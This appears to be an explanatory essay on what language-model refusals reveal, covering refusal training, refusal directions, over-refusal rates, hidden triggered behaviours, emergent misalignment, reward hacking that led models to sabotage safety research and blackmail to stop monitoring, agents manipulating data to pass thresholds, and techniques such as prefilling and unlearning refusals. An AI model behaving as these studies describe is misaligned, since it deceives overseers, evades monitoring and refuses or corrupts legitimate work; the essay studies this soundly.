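# What a language model's refusals reveal about its other behaviours, and how those behaviours can be searched for

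## What is a refusal, and what would it mean for a behaviour to be hidden?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build chat assistants from these models train them to decline some requests, and a response that does so is called a refusal. For example, a user who asks how to make methamphetamine will typically get a short apology and nothing else. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce OpenAI's account of its safety training.

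People know about this behaviour because developers wrote a policy on drugs, trained their models to follow it, and then checked that they did. But the models also learned from an enormous amount of other text, and nobody wrote down everything they picked up from it. They may have learned other behaviours that nobody planned or tested for, and those could have gone unnoticed.

### How a model learns to refuse

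Training has two main phases. In pre-training, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no fixed role. In post-training, developers then turn the base model into an assistant.

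Developers usually start post-training by training the model to imitate good replies to example prompts. For a forbidden request, the good reply is a polite refusal. Next, they use preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt, to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

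*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the published recipe for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a collection of requests that an assistant should not simply go along with, supplies 10,957 of the examples (about half a percent) and 2,203 of the pairs.

People do not write most of this material by hand. For the earlier Olmo 2, according to *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the developers sampled answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, grade them. The top answer became the preferred one, and a random pick from the rest became the rejected one. They made 378,341 pairs this way. Probably nobody read them all, and the model could learn unintended differences between the preferred and rejected answers along with the intended ones.

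OpenAI's procedure, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, puts more weight on reasoning. Staff attach the relevant safety policy to a prompt, instruct a model to consult it, and record both the reasoning and the answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy text from the prompt and train on what is left, which teaches the model to reason from the policy without having it in view. In the reinforcement learning stage, the older method rewarded a model for correctly refusing or complying. For GPT-5 the company switched to a reward of

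r = h × s

where s, between 0 and 1, measures how well the answer keeps to the policy, and h, also between 0 and 1, measures how helpful it is. A serious violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however useful it might be. A bare apology may have s = 1 but a low h, so it earns little, and the model does better by explaining itself and offering something safe instead. OpenAI's name for the result is "safe-completions". It also blurs the edge of the thing this section is trying to define, since a model trained this way may give a general outline and withhold the working details. Whether that counts as a refusal depends on who is counting.

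Post-training greatly reduces how often a model gives unsafe answers, though the rate doesn't fall at every stage. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 after each stage on SORRY-Bench, a standard set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After training on example answers, the rate was 3.0%. The preference stage raised it, and the final Instruct model's rate was 3.9%.

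### Refusal before chat training

The base model gave unsafe answers to only 39.0% of the requests, before anyone had trained it as an assistant. Some of its other responses may have been rambling rather than refusals, but some base models do refuse, which surprised the researchers who checked.

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, although researchers had commonly assumed that refusal came only from post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) put 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so the count probably missed some.

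LLaMA 1 7B also refused about half the time, in shorter and blunter terms than its chat version. Its web text all predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which counts against the explanation that ChatGPT's refusals had leaked into the training text. Readers of the post suggested instead that developers now filter unsafe text out of pre-training data and mix in synthetic instructions, so a recent "base model" no longer simply imitates the internet. Kissane and colleagues accepted this as a limitation. The differences between newer models fit the idea that the pre-training method matters. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), base versions of Qwen, LLaMA and Ministral refused 97.5%, 47.5% and 29.5% of the same 200 direct requests. Developers can also add safety behaviour deliberately during pre-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that a pre-training method based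 on safety reflection cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a variant.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied how training text produces such habits. They used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. An apologetic opening made the Olmo 3 base model favour refusing both harmful and harmless requests. They also tested whether links like this come from the data. The word "okay" opened 83% of the synthetic worked reasoning in part of Olmo's training text, so they replaced it with "chicken" throughout and retrained the model. Opening an answer with "chicken" now produced careful reasoning, and accuracy on a set of maths problems was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. In other contexts, the model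 still treated "chicken" as the word for the bird.

Post-training often strengthens something the model had already learned, so a list of what developers taught in post-training would leave out much of what the model does.

### One direction or several?

In 2024, refusal looked simple inside the model. A model's internal activity at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers, and a "direction" is a fixed pattern of change across that list. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (weights). In each model, they found one direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. When they added more of it, the model refused even a question about the health benefits of yoga.

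*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) complicates this by computing separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals over crime, replies to questions too vague to answer, and responses to requests for abilities the model lacks. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, typical pairs of directions in one model scored 0.4 to 0.6. Yet pushing a model along any of the directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones, though the manner of refusing varied with the direction. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features that the directions share, alongside specialised features for particular topics and styles. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

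In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) demonstrate the difference between whether a model refuses and how it refuses. They added the direction associated with harmful content in Gemma 2 9B while the model was answering questions about its own instructions. The model mostly went on refusing, but its safety vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 hits per hundred tokens, and it began to talk about harm instead of about being an AI. The test used only ten prompts, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation of a refusal as an account of what caused it to refuse.

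Refusal is even more complicated in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that whether a model refuses depends partly on which chain of thought it happens to produce, and that removing a single direction suppresses refusal less reliably than in ordinary chat models.

### "Can't" and "won't"

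A model that says "I can't help with that" may or may not be able to do what was asked. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make an obscure controlled drug may have learned the procedure from chemistry texts, or it may only be able to give a plausible but confused answer.

Researchers distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do under some prompt or after slight further training, from its propensity, which is how often it does something in a stated set of situations. The drug refusal is evidence about propensity, but it doesn't show whether the model can do the task. To find that out, someone has to get the model to attempt it and have a chemist check the result.

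A failure can also be mistaken for a refusal, because a model that fails at a harmful task can score as well on a safety test as one that declines it. Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that gave no final answer to more than a third of the requests in one benchmark. Of the answers it gave, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the model had not refused any more requests.

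*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the difference between "can't" and "won't" shows up inside the model. It used 213 sets of four matched questions: one about something fictional or unknowable, one about something sensitive, and an answerable counterpart to each. The two kinds of refusal shared much of their direction (0.70 to 0.79 on the scale above). A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on refusals from ignorance detected safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. Son and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model first determines that it will refuse, and determines why in its later layers. If they are right, the two kinds of refusal differ only partly inside the model, and the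 wording of a reply is a poor way to tell them apart.

### A refusal is a rate

An assistant usually chooses its words with some randomness, so it may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. Each request therefore has a refusal rate, which is the fraction of sampled responses in which the model refuses. A benchmark averages these rates over many requests.

The wording of a request considerably affects how often models refuse it. In the Wharton study *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) held 126,000 conversations with three commercial models about making regulated drugs. They chose this topic because models neither always refused nor always answered. Changing how the user phrased the request raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 answered a dry request for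 technical figures on igniting a fireworks material but refused a slightly more pointed request for the same figures.

Whether a model refuses also depends on its settings. When Latif and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of one small Qwen3 model, without changing its weights, unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. Models also differ widely. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. Its makers have not disclosed how they trained it to behave, so outsiders can only guess why. "This model refuses drug questions" is shorthand for a claim about how one model responds to particular wordings, under particular settings, over some number of tries.

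### Four ways to escape notice

A behaviour can go unnoticed for at least four reasons, and each requires a different kind of search. The everyday examples below are invented.

An unexamined behaviour is one that would be plain to see if anyone tested for it, but nobody has. Suppose an assistant gives curt replies to anyone who writes in Welsh. Ten messages would expose this, but it stays unknown if no tester writes Welsh. Refusal in base models was close to being an unexamined behaviour before 2024. Developers' tests always cover a finite list of things that somebody thought of. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a set of safety tests carried over from earlier models and adds four held-out ones, on toxic text, harmful requests, weapons-related knowledge and social bias. None of those four would detect curt replies to messages in Welsh.

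A behaviour can be hidden because it is rare. If an assistant leaves the boiling time out of one bean recipe in 50,000, a tester who reads a thousand recipes has about a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But if users ask for a million bean recipes a day, around twenty of those recipes will lack the boiling time.

A hidden behaviour needs a trigger, meaning a feature of the prompt or situation that makes the behaviour appear. For example, an assistant might recommend one hotel chain only to travellers who mention a dog. Dog owners would see this often, but other users never would. The "chicken" model is a real case, and someone who chatted with it about recipes would have had no reason to suspect anything. Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces one to the ordinary preference training of Olmo 2, which left the model prone to comply with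 harmful requests when a distractor is present.

A behaviour can be hidden in the sense that the model denies it. For example, an assistant might praise every poem that users show it but, when asked whether it flatters people, reply that it gives honest criticism. This need not be a lie in the human sense. The model generates descriptions of itself by the same process as all its other text, and nothing guarantees that they match its conduct. A model may also give no description when asked. Gemma 2 9B refused or deflected every question about its own instructions in the small set that Khindkar and Povarova used.

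From here on, a hidden behaviour is one that ordinary tests miss because it is rare, it depends on a trigger, or the model denies it when asked. A behaviour can be hidden in more than one of these ways, as it would be if the hotel assistant also denied its preference.

### Looking for behaviours nobody has named

Elicitation means bringing out a behaviour by searching for inputs that trigger it or by changing the model. An alignment audit is a broader investigation into whether a model has unintended behaviours or aims, including ones that nobody named beforehand. Auditors have no list of the model's actual behaviours and aims to check their results against, so if they find nothing unintended, there may be nothing to find or their method may have missed it.

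Model organisms are a way around this. The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice in place of people. Here it means a model that researchers deliberately trained to have a known flaw, so that they can test whether others can find the flaw using a given method. The Olmo 2 case is an "in-the-wild" variant, because its flaw came from ordinary training.

Testing at this scale produces far more text than people can read, so researchers usually use a judge model, a language model that classifies whether a response shows the behaviour. Meincke and colleagues used one to sort replies into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and checked it against two human raters. The correlation was about 0.73, which is good but leaves room for disagreement over individual replies. Latif and colleagues warn that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable,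 so a figure of 4% from one judge and 8% from another may describe the same conduct. Researchers can also use a language model, called an investigator agent, to plan and run tests on another model.

The methods a tester can use depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read answers, which was enough for the Wharton team. White-box access lets a tester inspect or change the weights and internal activity, which the work on refusal directions required. Prefilling requires an intermediate level of access, because the tester doesn't change the weights but must control how the answer begins. Companies that sell access to their models usually hide both the weights and the chain of thought. As a result, the detailed evidence about what happens inside a model when it refuses comes from open models, most of them small, while outsiders must judge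 the leading commercial assistants mostly by their answers.

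## Does refusing one kind of request show that other behaviours are hidden?

When an assistant refuses to explain how to make methamphetamine, the refusal doesn't prove that the assistant also has behaviours nobody has seen, and by itself hardly makes them more likely. A better argument for hidden behaviours is that a refusal shows that developers changed the model by training it, and that training tends to change more than developers intend. But most of the evidence for this argument comes from training that had nothing to do with refusals.

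### Why a refusal isn't proof

A refusal does not imply a hidden behaviour. For example, a library terminal might print "I can't help with that" when a reader types any of fifty banned words, and otherwise print the shelf number of the book that best matches the query. The whole program would fit on a page and have no further behaviour worth looking for.

A language model is very different from a one-page program, because it learned from more text than anyone could read. That could be a reason to suspect hidden behaviours, but it applies just as well to a model that answers everything, so it doesn't show that a refusal is evidence of them.

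Providers of commercial models often run a separate classifier that screens requests and can stop one before the model has finished answering, or even started. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six commercial models and used the technical data returned with each reply to work out what had stopped each blocked request. Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and the classifier stopped another 794 requests, 517 of which came from test sets of harmless prompts. About half of the refusals that a user would have seen therefore came from a different program and are not evidence of how Anthropic trained Opus 5 itself. The number of classifier blocks varied widely between products, with 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5 mini.

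### Why a refusal is weak evidence

A refusal could still make a hidden behaviour more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let H stand for "this assistant has a hidden behaviour" and R for "this assistant refuses the drug question". Then

P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) / [P(R | H) × P(H) + P(R | not H) × P(not H)]

where P(H) is the probability of a hidden behaviour before anyone sees the refusal, and P(H | R) is the probability afterwards.

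Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of assistants have a hidden behaviour, that 99% of those refuse the drug question, and that 98% of the others refuse it too. Out of 1,000 assistants, 200 have a hidden behaviour, and 198 of them refuse. Of the other 800, 784 refuse. In total, 982 assistants refuse, and 198 of those have a hidden behaviour. Seeing an assistant refuse therefore raises the probability that it has a hidden behaviour from 20% to only about 20.2%.

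The estimate barely changes because nearly every assistant in both groups refuses. Swapping the two refusal rates lowers it slightly, to 19.8%. It isn't obvious which group refuses more often among real assistants.

It is fairly realistic to assume that the rates are close. All six models Jordan tested refused most of the prompts in the harmful test sets. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models can still refuse direct harmful requests after training has made them broadly malicious. Researchers have also planted behaviours in models that otherwise act normally.

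An unusual refusal is more informative, because assistants without the suspected behaviour would rarely produce it. Suppose an assistant will discuss product recalls at every carmaker except one. To use invented numbers again, a tester might initially have put the chance that someone trained it to protect that carmaker at 1%. If 60% of assistants with such training would refuse, but only 0.1% of those without it, the probability rises to about 86%.

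### Refusals of harmless requests

The argument from training starts from the fact that post-training makes refusals much more common. A refusal is therefore evidence that post-training changed the model, though not proof, since some base models refuse too. The argument's more important claim is that training a model on one thing also changes other things.

The most familiar example is over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign. A typical case is refusing to explain how to kill a stuck computer process. Developers want the model to refuse requests for help with violence, and some of what it learns carries over to harmless requests that use similar words.

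Jordan's measurements, from August 2026, are among the most recent. Jordan sent each prompt to each model once and counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it one. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among the six models, excluding requests that a separate classifier blocked.

| Test set | Kind of request | Prompts | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
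|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | harmless | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | harmless | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | harmless | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |
| StrongREJECT | harmful | 313 | 80.8% | 97.8% |
| HarmBench | harmful | 191 | 59.7% | 98.4% |

XSTest is one of the older tests, and current models hardly ever fail it. They still refuse many of the prompts in newer sets, but the designers of those sets looked for harmless requests that models were likely to refuse, so the 45.2% doesn't estimate how often a model turns away ordinary users. It does suggest that developers have reduced over-refusal most on the kinds of prompt people already knew about.

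Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Haiku 4.5 has the highest rate in four of the five rows, and the six models rank in the same order on OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench, except that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash swap places. We would expect this pattern if training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones, but six models is a small sample, and the classifier complicates the figures for Opus 5. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so an outsider who counted both as the model's refusals would overstate its over-refusal almost fourfold.

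Over-refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. Jordan tried looking only for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply. GPT-5 mini often opened with such a phrase and then answered, so this method gave it a refusal rate of 32.8% across all the prompts, compared with 20.9% according to the judges. Opus 5 tends to decline in a conversational tone, so the method undercounted its refusals, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

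### Removing refusals on one subject

Comparing finished products can't show what caused the over-refusal. An experiment is better for this. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) ran one in reverse, training two open models to stop refusing on one subject. They then measured refusals on six others. The models were Mistral and Qwen, each with about 7 billion parameters.

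They first collected the model's own refusals on the chosen subject, and then trained it to make those refusals less likely, without showing it any harmful answers. The quantity that training reduces is

L = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β × log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)])

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's original refusal, and π_old and π_new are the probabilities of that refusal before and after the change. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. L gets smaller as the new model becomes less likely to give the refusal.

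Removing refusals on general safety topics also reduced refusals on other topics. In Mistral, refusals fell from 94% to 37% on general safety topics, from 67% to 10% on cybersecurity, and from 96.5% to 39.5% on requests involving bias. Mistral's refusals of toxic requests hardly changed (100% to 96.5%), but Qwen's fell to 71%. Qwen's refusals on XSTest, which Mushtaq and colleagues used to measure over-refusal, also fell, from 51.5% to 10.5%.

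Removing only the cybersecurity refusals affected other refusals much less. In Mistral, the main side effect was that refusals on general safety prompts fell from 94% to 64%. In Qwen, the largest was a fall of about ten points on sensitive content. Mushtaq and colleagues found a similar pattern inside the unmodified Mistral. Its internal activity on safety prompts overlapped with its activity on every other subject, but its activity on cybersecurity prompts overlapped mainly with that on safety prompts. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features.

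Adding refusals from the other subjects to the training partly reversed the side effects. Mistral's refusal rate returned to 69.5% on cybersecurity but recovered only to 56.5% on bias.

This is good evidence that refusals on different subjects are connected. However, Mushtaq and colleagues only removed refusals, and adding them might not have the opposite effect. They also measured only refusals and general knowledge. If training on something else makes a model less willing to refuse questions about hacking, the change is important, but a tester with a standard list would detect it.

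### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this side effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that goes against what developers and users want.

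Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code, but with users asking for it for a legitimate purpose such as a class on security. Neither set produced the broad misbehaviour, so the insecure code didn't seem to be enough by itself. The researchers attributed the misbehaviour to the model generalising from apparent malice, since an assistant looks malicious when it secretly leaves security holes in someone's program but not when it supplies examples for a teacher.

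The best-known estimate of how often this happens is 20% of answers, but it comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences instead of the questions. One sentence described the speaker being betrayed by someone they trusted and left the speaker's response blank. In the completion from a model trained on secure code, the speaker ended the friendship. When the same model was trained on insecure code, its completion had the speaker threaten the person with a gun. A judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10. Because almost any fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour slightly worse, they counted a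 model as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code.

The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. The misbehaviour also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 without significant misalignment, but its misalignment increased rapidly after that. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping early. This only helps developers who check for misalignment during training.

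Results from small models are similarly uneven. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models of 8 to 9 billion parameters fine-tuned on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice. Only one became significantly misaligned, on 18% of answers, and the researchers attribute the low rates in the rest to ordinary chat data in the training mix. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, so even a misaligned model won't answer every question badly. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards, which suggests that some of the unevenness predates the fine-tuning.

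To find a cause, OpenAI's researchers compared the model's internal features before and after training on bad advice. Among the features that had grown most active, several were related to "misaligned personas", roughly the characters of villains. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, which summarises this work, reports that the features were causally linked to the bad behaviour. On this account, the training makes the model more likely to play a kind of character it had already learned from its pre-training text, rather than teaching it hundreds of separate bad habits.

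### Misbehaviour that survives the repair

Emergent misalignment of this kind would be easy to notice, because anyone who chatted with the insecure-code model for an hour would probably see something alarming. The question of hidden behaviours depends more on what happens when developers try to fix such a model.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues later found that this kind of repair can leave some misbehaviour that a trigger in the prompt brings out. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The repaired model gave almost no bad answers to the usual questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the original training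 data, bad answers became about ten times as common. The rate was still only 0.41%, so most of the misbehaviour had gone.

Much more misbehaviour remains when the good and bad examples are in the same training set. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. The model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but to 25.0% when the prompt had the coding format. For GPT-4.1, the figure with the coding format was 43.3%.

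Another experiment used recipes that contained poison only when the dish contained fish. A version of GPT-4o trained on a set with 20% poisoned recipes gave no bad answers to the standard questions, but gave bad answers 8.7% of the time to someone who said they were bored on a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to mention fish.

They also retested the control set in which users had asked for insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on this set still seemed fine on the usual questions, but it gave bad answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o almost never did this. So at least one model trained on a control set that had looked clean in 2025 had a hidden behaviour, which they found a year later using new prompts.

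### Cheating in training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Anthropic published in November 2025, is harder to dismiss as an artefact of odd data than the results from training on poisoned recipes, which nobody would use for a commercial assistant. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the task. For example, a model told to write a program that passes some tests might write one that quits before the tests run.

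MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks where such cheating was possible. The models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research, according to Dubiński and colleagues and *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Anthropic then gave these models safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled chat, but as much as 70% of it remained on some measures in agentic tests, where the model acts through tools over many steps.

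This is probably the closest thing to a documented case of what the suspicious user fears. Standard safety training made the model look well behaved in conversation, but it kept misbehaving in a kind of work that companies now routinely give to models. Nobody planted the remaining misbehaviour. However, the 70% is the highest figure across several tests, and outsiders can't inspect the company's models and training methods that produced it.

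Jose and Stastny rebuilt the first half of the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered so that an honest solution would fail, and told it which cheats would work. They measured misalignment with an investigator agent that ran the model through 101 scenarios, and with two longer tests, one in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one in which it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The overall score was the average of ten measures, and the five runs in which the model learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs in which it never learned to cheat showed no comparable increase.

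They also confirmed one of Anthropic's remedies, inoculation prompting. During training, the model's instructions state that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but its other behaviour stays close to that of models that never cheated. Anthropic reported that this reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%. The result may not be general, since another outside replication found no measurable benefit. In simpler experiments, Dubiński and colleagues also found that phrases resembling the inoculation prompt could become triggers.

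Jose and Stastny's main experiment is worrying for anyone who relies on asking a model about itself. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained a copy of the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They hoped this training would keep the model from associating cheating with being bad. The copy then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, its scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents.

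### What this has to do with refusing

Over-refusal and the experiment by Mushtaq and colleagues both show that refusals on one subject are tied to refusals on others. The rest of this evidence doesn't concern refusals. Emergent misalignment came from training on insecure code or bad advice, and Anthropic's result came from training on programming tasks. These findings support the general claim that training a model on one task changes its behaviour on others, but they don't show that training it to refuse drug questions makes it dishonest or prone to sabotage.

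Narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned even if the model never learned to refuse, which counts against a special role for refusals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training, also became broadly misaligned when OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it on bad advice.

One hint in the other direction is Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models that behaved better to begin with worsened more when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), even after allowing for model size. Perhaps safety training has effects that later training can easily undo. But Schreiber and Goldstein warn that these models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

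To help answer this question, researchers could give two copies of a base model the same post-training, except that only one learns to refuse, and then compare how the copies behave in areas such as honesty, coding and tool use. None of the studies above did this.

Without it, the argument from training is a reason to expect unintended behaviours in any model that has had a lot of post-training, and a good reason to look for them. But anyone who uses a commercial assistant already knows that it has had a lot of post-training, so seeing it refuse a drug question adds almost no evidence. In the earlier example, these findings affect whether the starting figure should be 20% or higher, but they hardly affect the increase from 20% to 20.2%.

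### Does refusing well make a model safe?

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model is safe because it refuses every harmful request on a test. This is probably more common, because companies publish refusal rates and a high one is reassuring. But Anthropic's reward-hacking models misbehaved when given tools, even though chat tests had found no problems.

Even a small change of setting can affect how often a model misbehaves. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes two tasks in which an agent analyses experimental data, checks whether the results meet a statistical threshold and writes a report. When the report was for a journal submission, the models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs, frequently by manipulating the data so that the results would pass. When it was for renewing a research grant, the same models misbehaved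 in only 4.5%. Someone who tested only the grant task would have missed most of this misbehaviour. A refusal test would not have revealed it either, because neither task involves a request that the model ought to refuse.

Good behaviour by a model working alone may not carry over to a group either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on tasks that included building software to prioritise patients with suspected sepsis. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore problems or treat them as somebody else's responsibility. More capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on another. Making one agent in the team responsible for safety restored the behaviour seen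 in single agents.

Refusal tests measure quite well whether a model helps people who ask for harmful things, though they were never meant to detect falsified data or careless teams. If a model refuses 98% of the requests in HarmBench, that is strong evidence that it will refuse most similar requests that are worded as plainly. This is worth knowing because people do make such requests. A low score gives the developer a clear problem to fix.

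Mushtaq and colleagues found that refusals on safety and cybersecurity fell together, which suggests that a refusal test on one subject gives some evidence about neighbouring subjects. It gives little evidence about distant ones, and how much a clean result can rule out also depends on how many prompts the tester tried. The evidence can also go out of date if the model is modified. After Mushtaq and colleagues removed Mistral's safety refusals, its score on a standard test of general knowledge dropped by only about one point, so a customer who checked only that the model still performed well would not have noticed that it had largely stopped refusing questions about cyberattacks.

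## Can everything a model refuses be listed?

A refusal test covers only the topics that somebody chose, so a model may also refuse topics that no test includes. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "refusal discovery" for finding every topic that a model refuses to discuss. On the one model with a published list to check against, the paper's method found most of the topics but did only slightly better than asking the model. The method also cannot show that a list is complete.

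### How the crawler works

The method, called the Iterated Prefill Crawler, resembles the programs that search engines use to explore the web by following links from page to page. It follows related terms instead of links. It starts from a single seed, the phrase "a sensitive topic", and repeats four steps:

1. The program asks the model about a seed and prefills the answer so that it begins as a list of subjects to avoid. The model continues the list. The program keeps only the first ten terms, because longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
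2. The program removes duplicates. It translates Chinese terms into English, converts each term into numbers that represent its meaning, and drops any term too close to one it already has. The researchers chose the cut-off using 154 pairs of terms that they had labelled by hand.
3. The model writes six requests for help with each new term, and then receives them as ordinary prompts without prefilling. If it refuses to write or answer at least half of them, the term counts as refused.
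4. Refused terms join the pool of seeds, and the program picks its next seed from the pool at random.

At the end, a judge model groups the surviving terms into topics.

The third step is essential because a model will continue almost any list with something plausible. The test removes terms that the model lists but will discuss. Omissions from the list are harder to fix. Rager and colleagues note on their project page that a model might systematically refuse a topic without ever listing it as forbidden.

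The 50% rule also hides partial refusals. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of refusing each request on a subject, independently of the others. The chance that it refuses at least three out of six is about 10%, so the crawler would usually leave the subject off the list. A model that explains the side effects of drugs but refuses to explain how to make them could therefore appear never to refuse drug questions.

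### Testing the crawler on a known list

Developers rarely publish everything they trained a model to refuse. Tulu-3-8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Its public safety data cover 36 topics, so Rager and colleagues could check how many of these topics the crawler found within 1,000 prompts. For comparison, they asked the model directly, in various ways, what it would refuse.

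| Type of request | Topics | Found by asking | Found by the crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or sensitive (six categories) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Incomplete or confused | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Treats the model as a person | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Has no definite answer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks for something the model can't do | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 28 | 30 |

The paper reports a recall (the share of known topics found) of 0.83 for the crawler and 0.77 for asking. The abstract says the crawler found 31 topics, but the results by category add up to 30, which matches the 0.83. A difference of two topics on one model could easily be luck, and asking needed fewer prompts.

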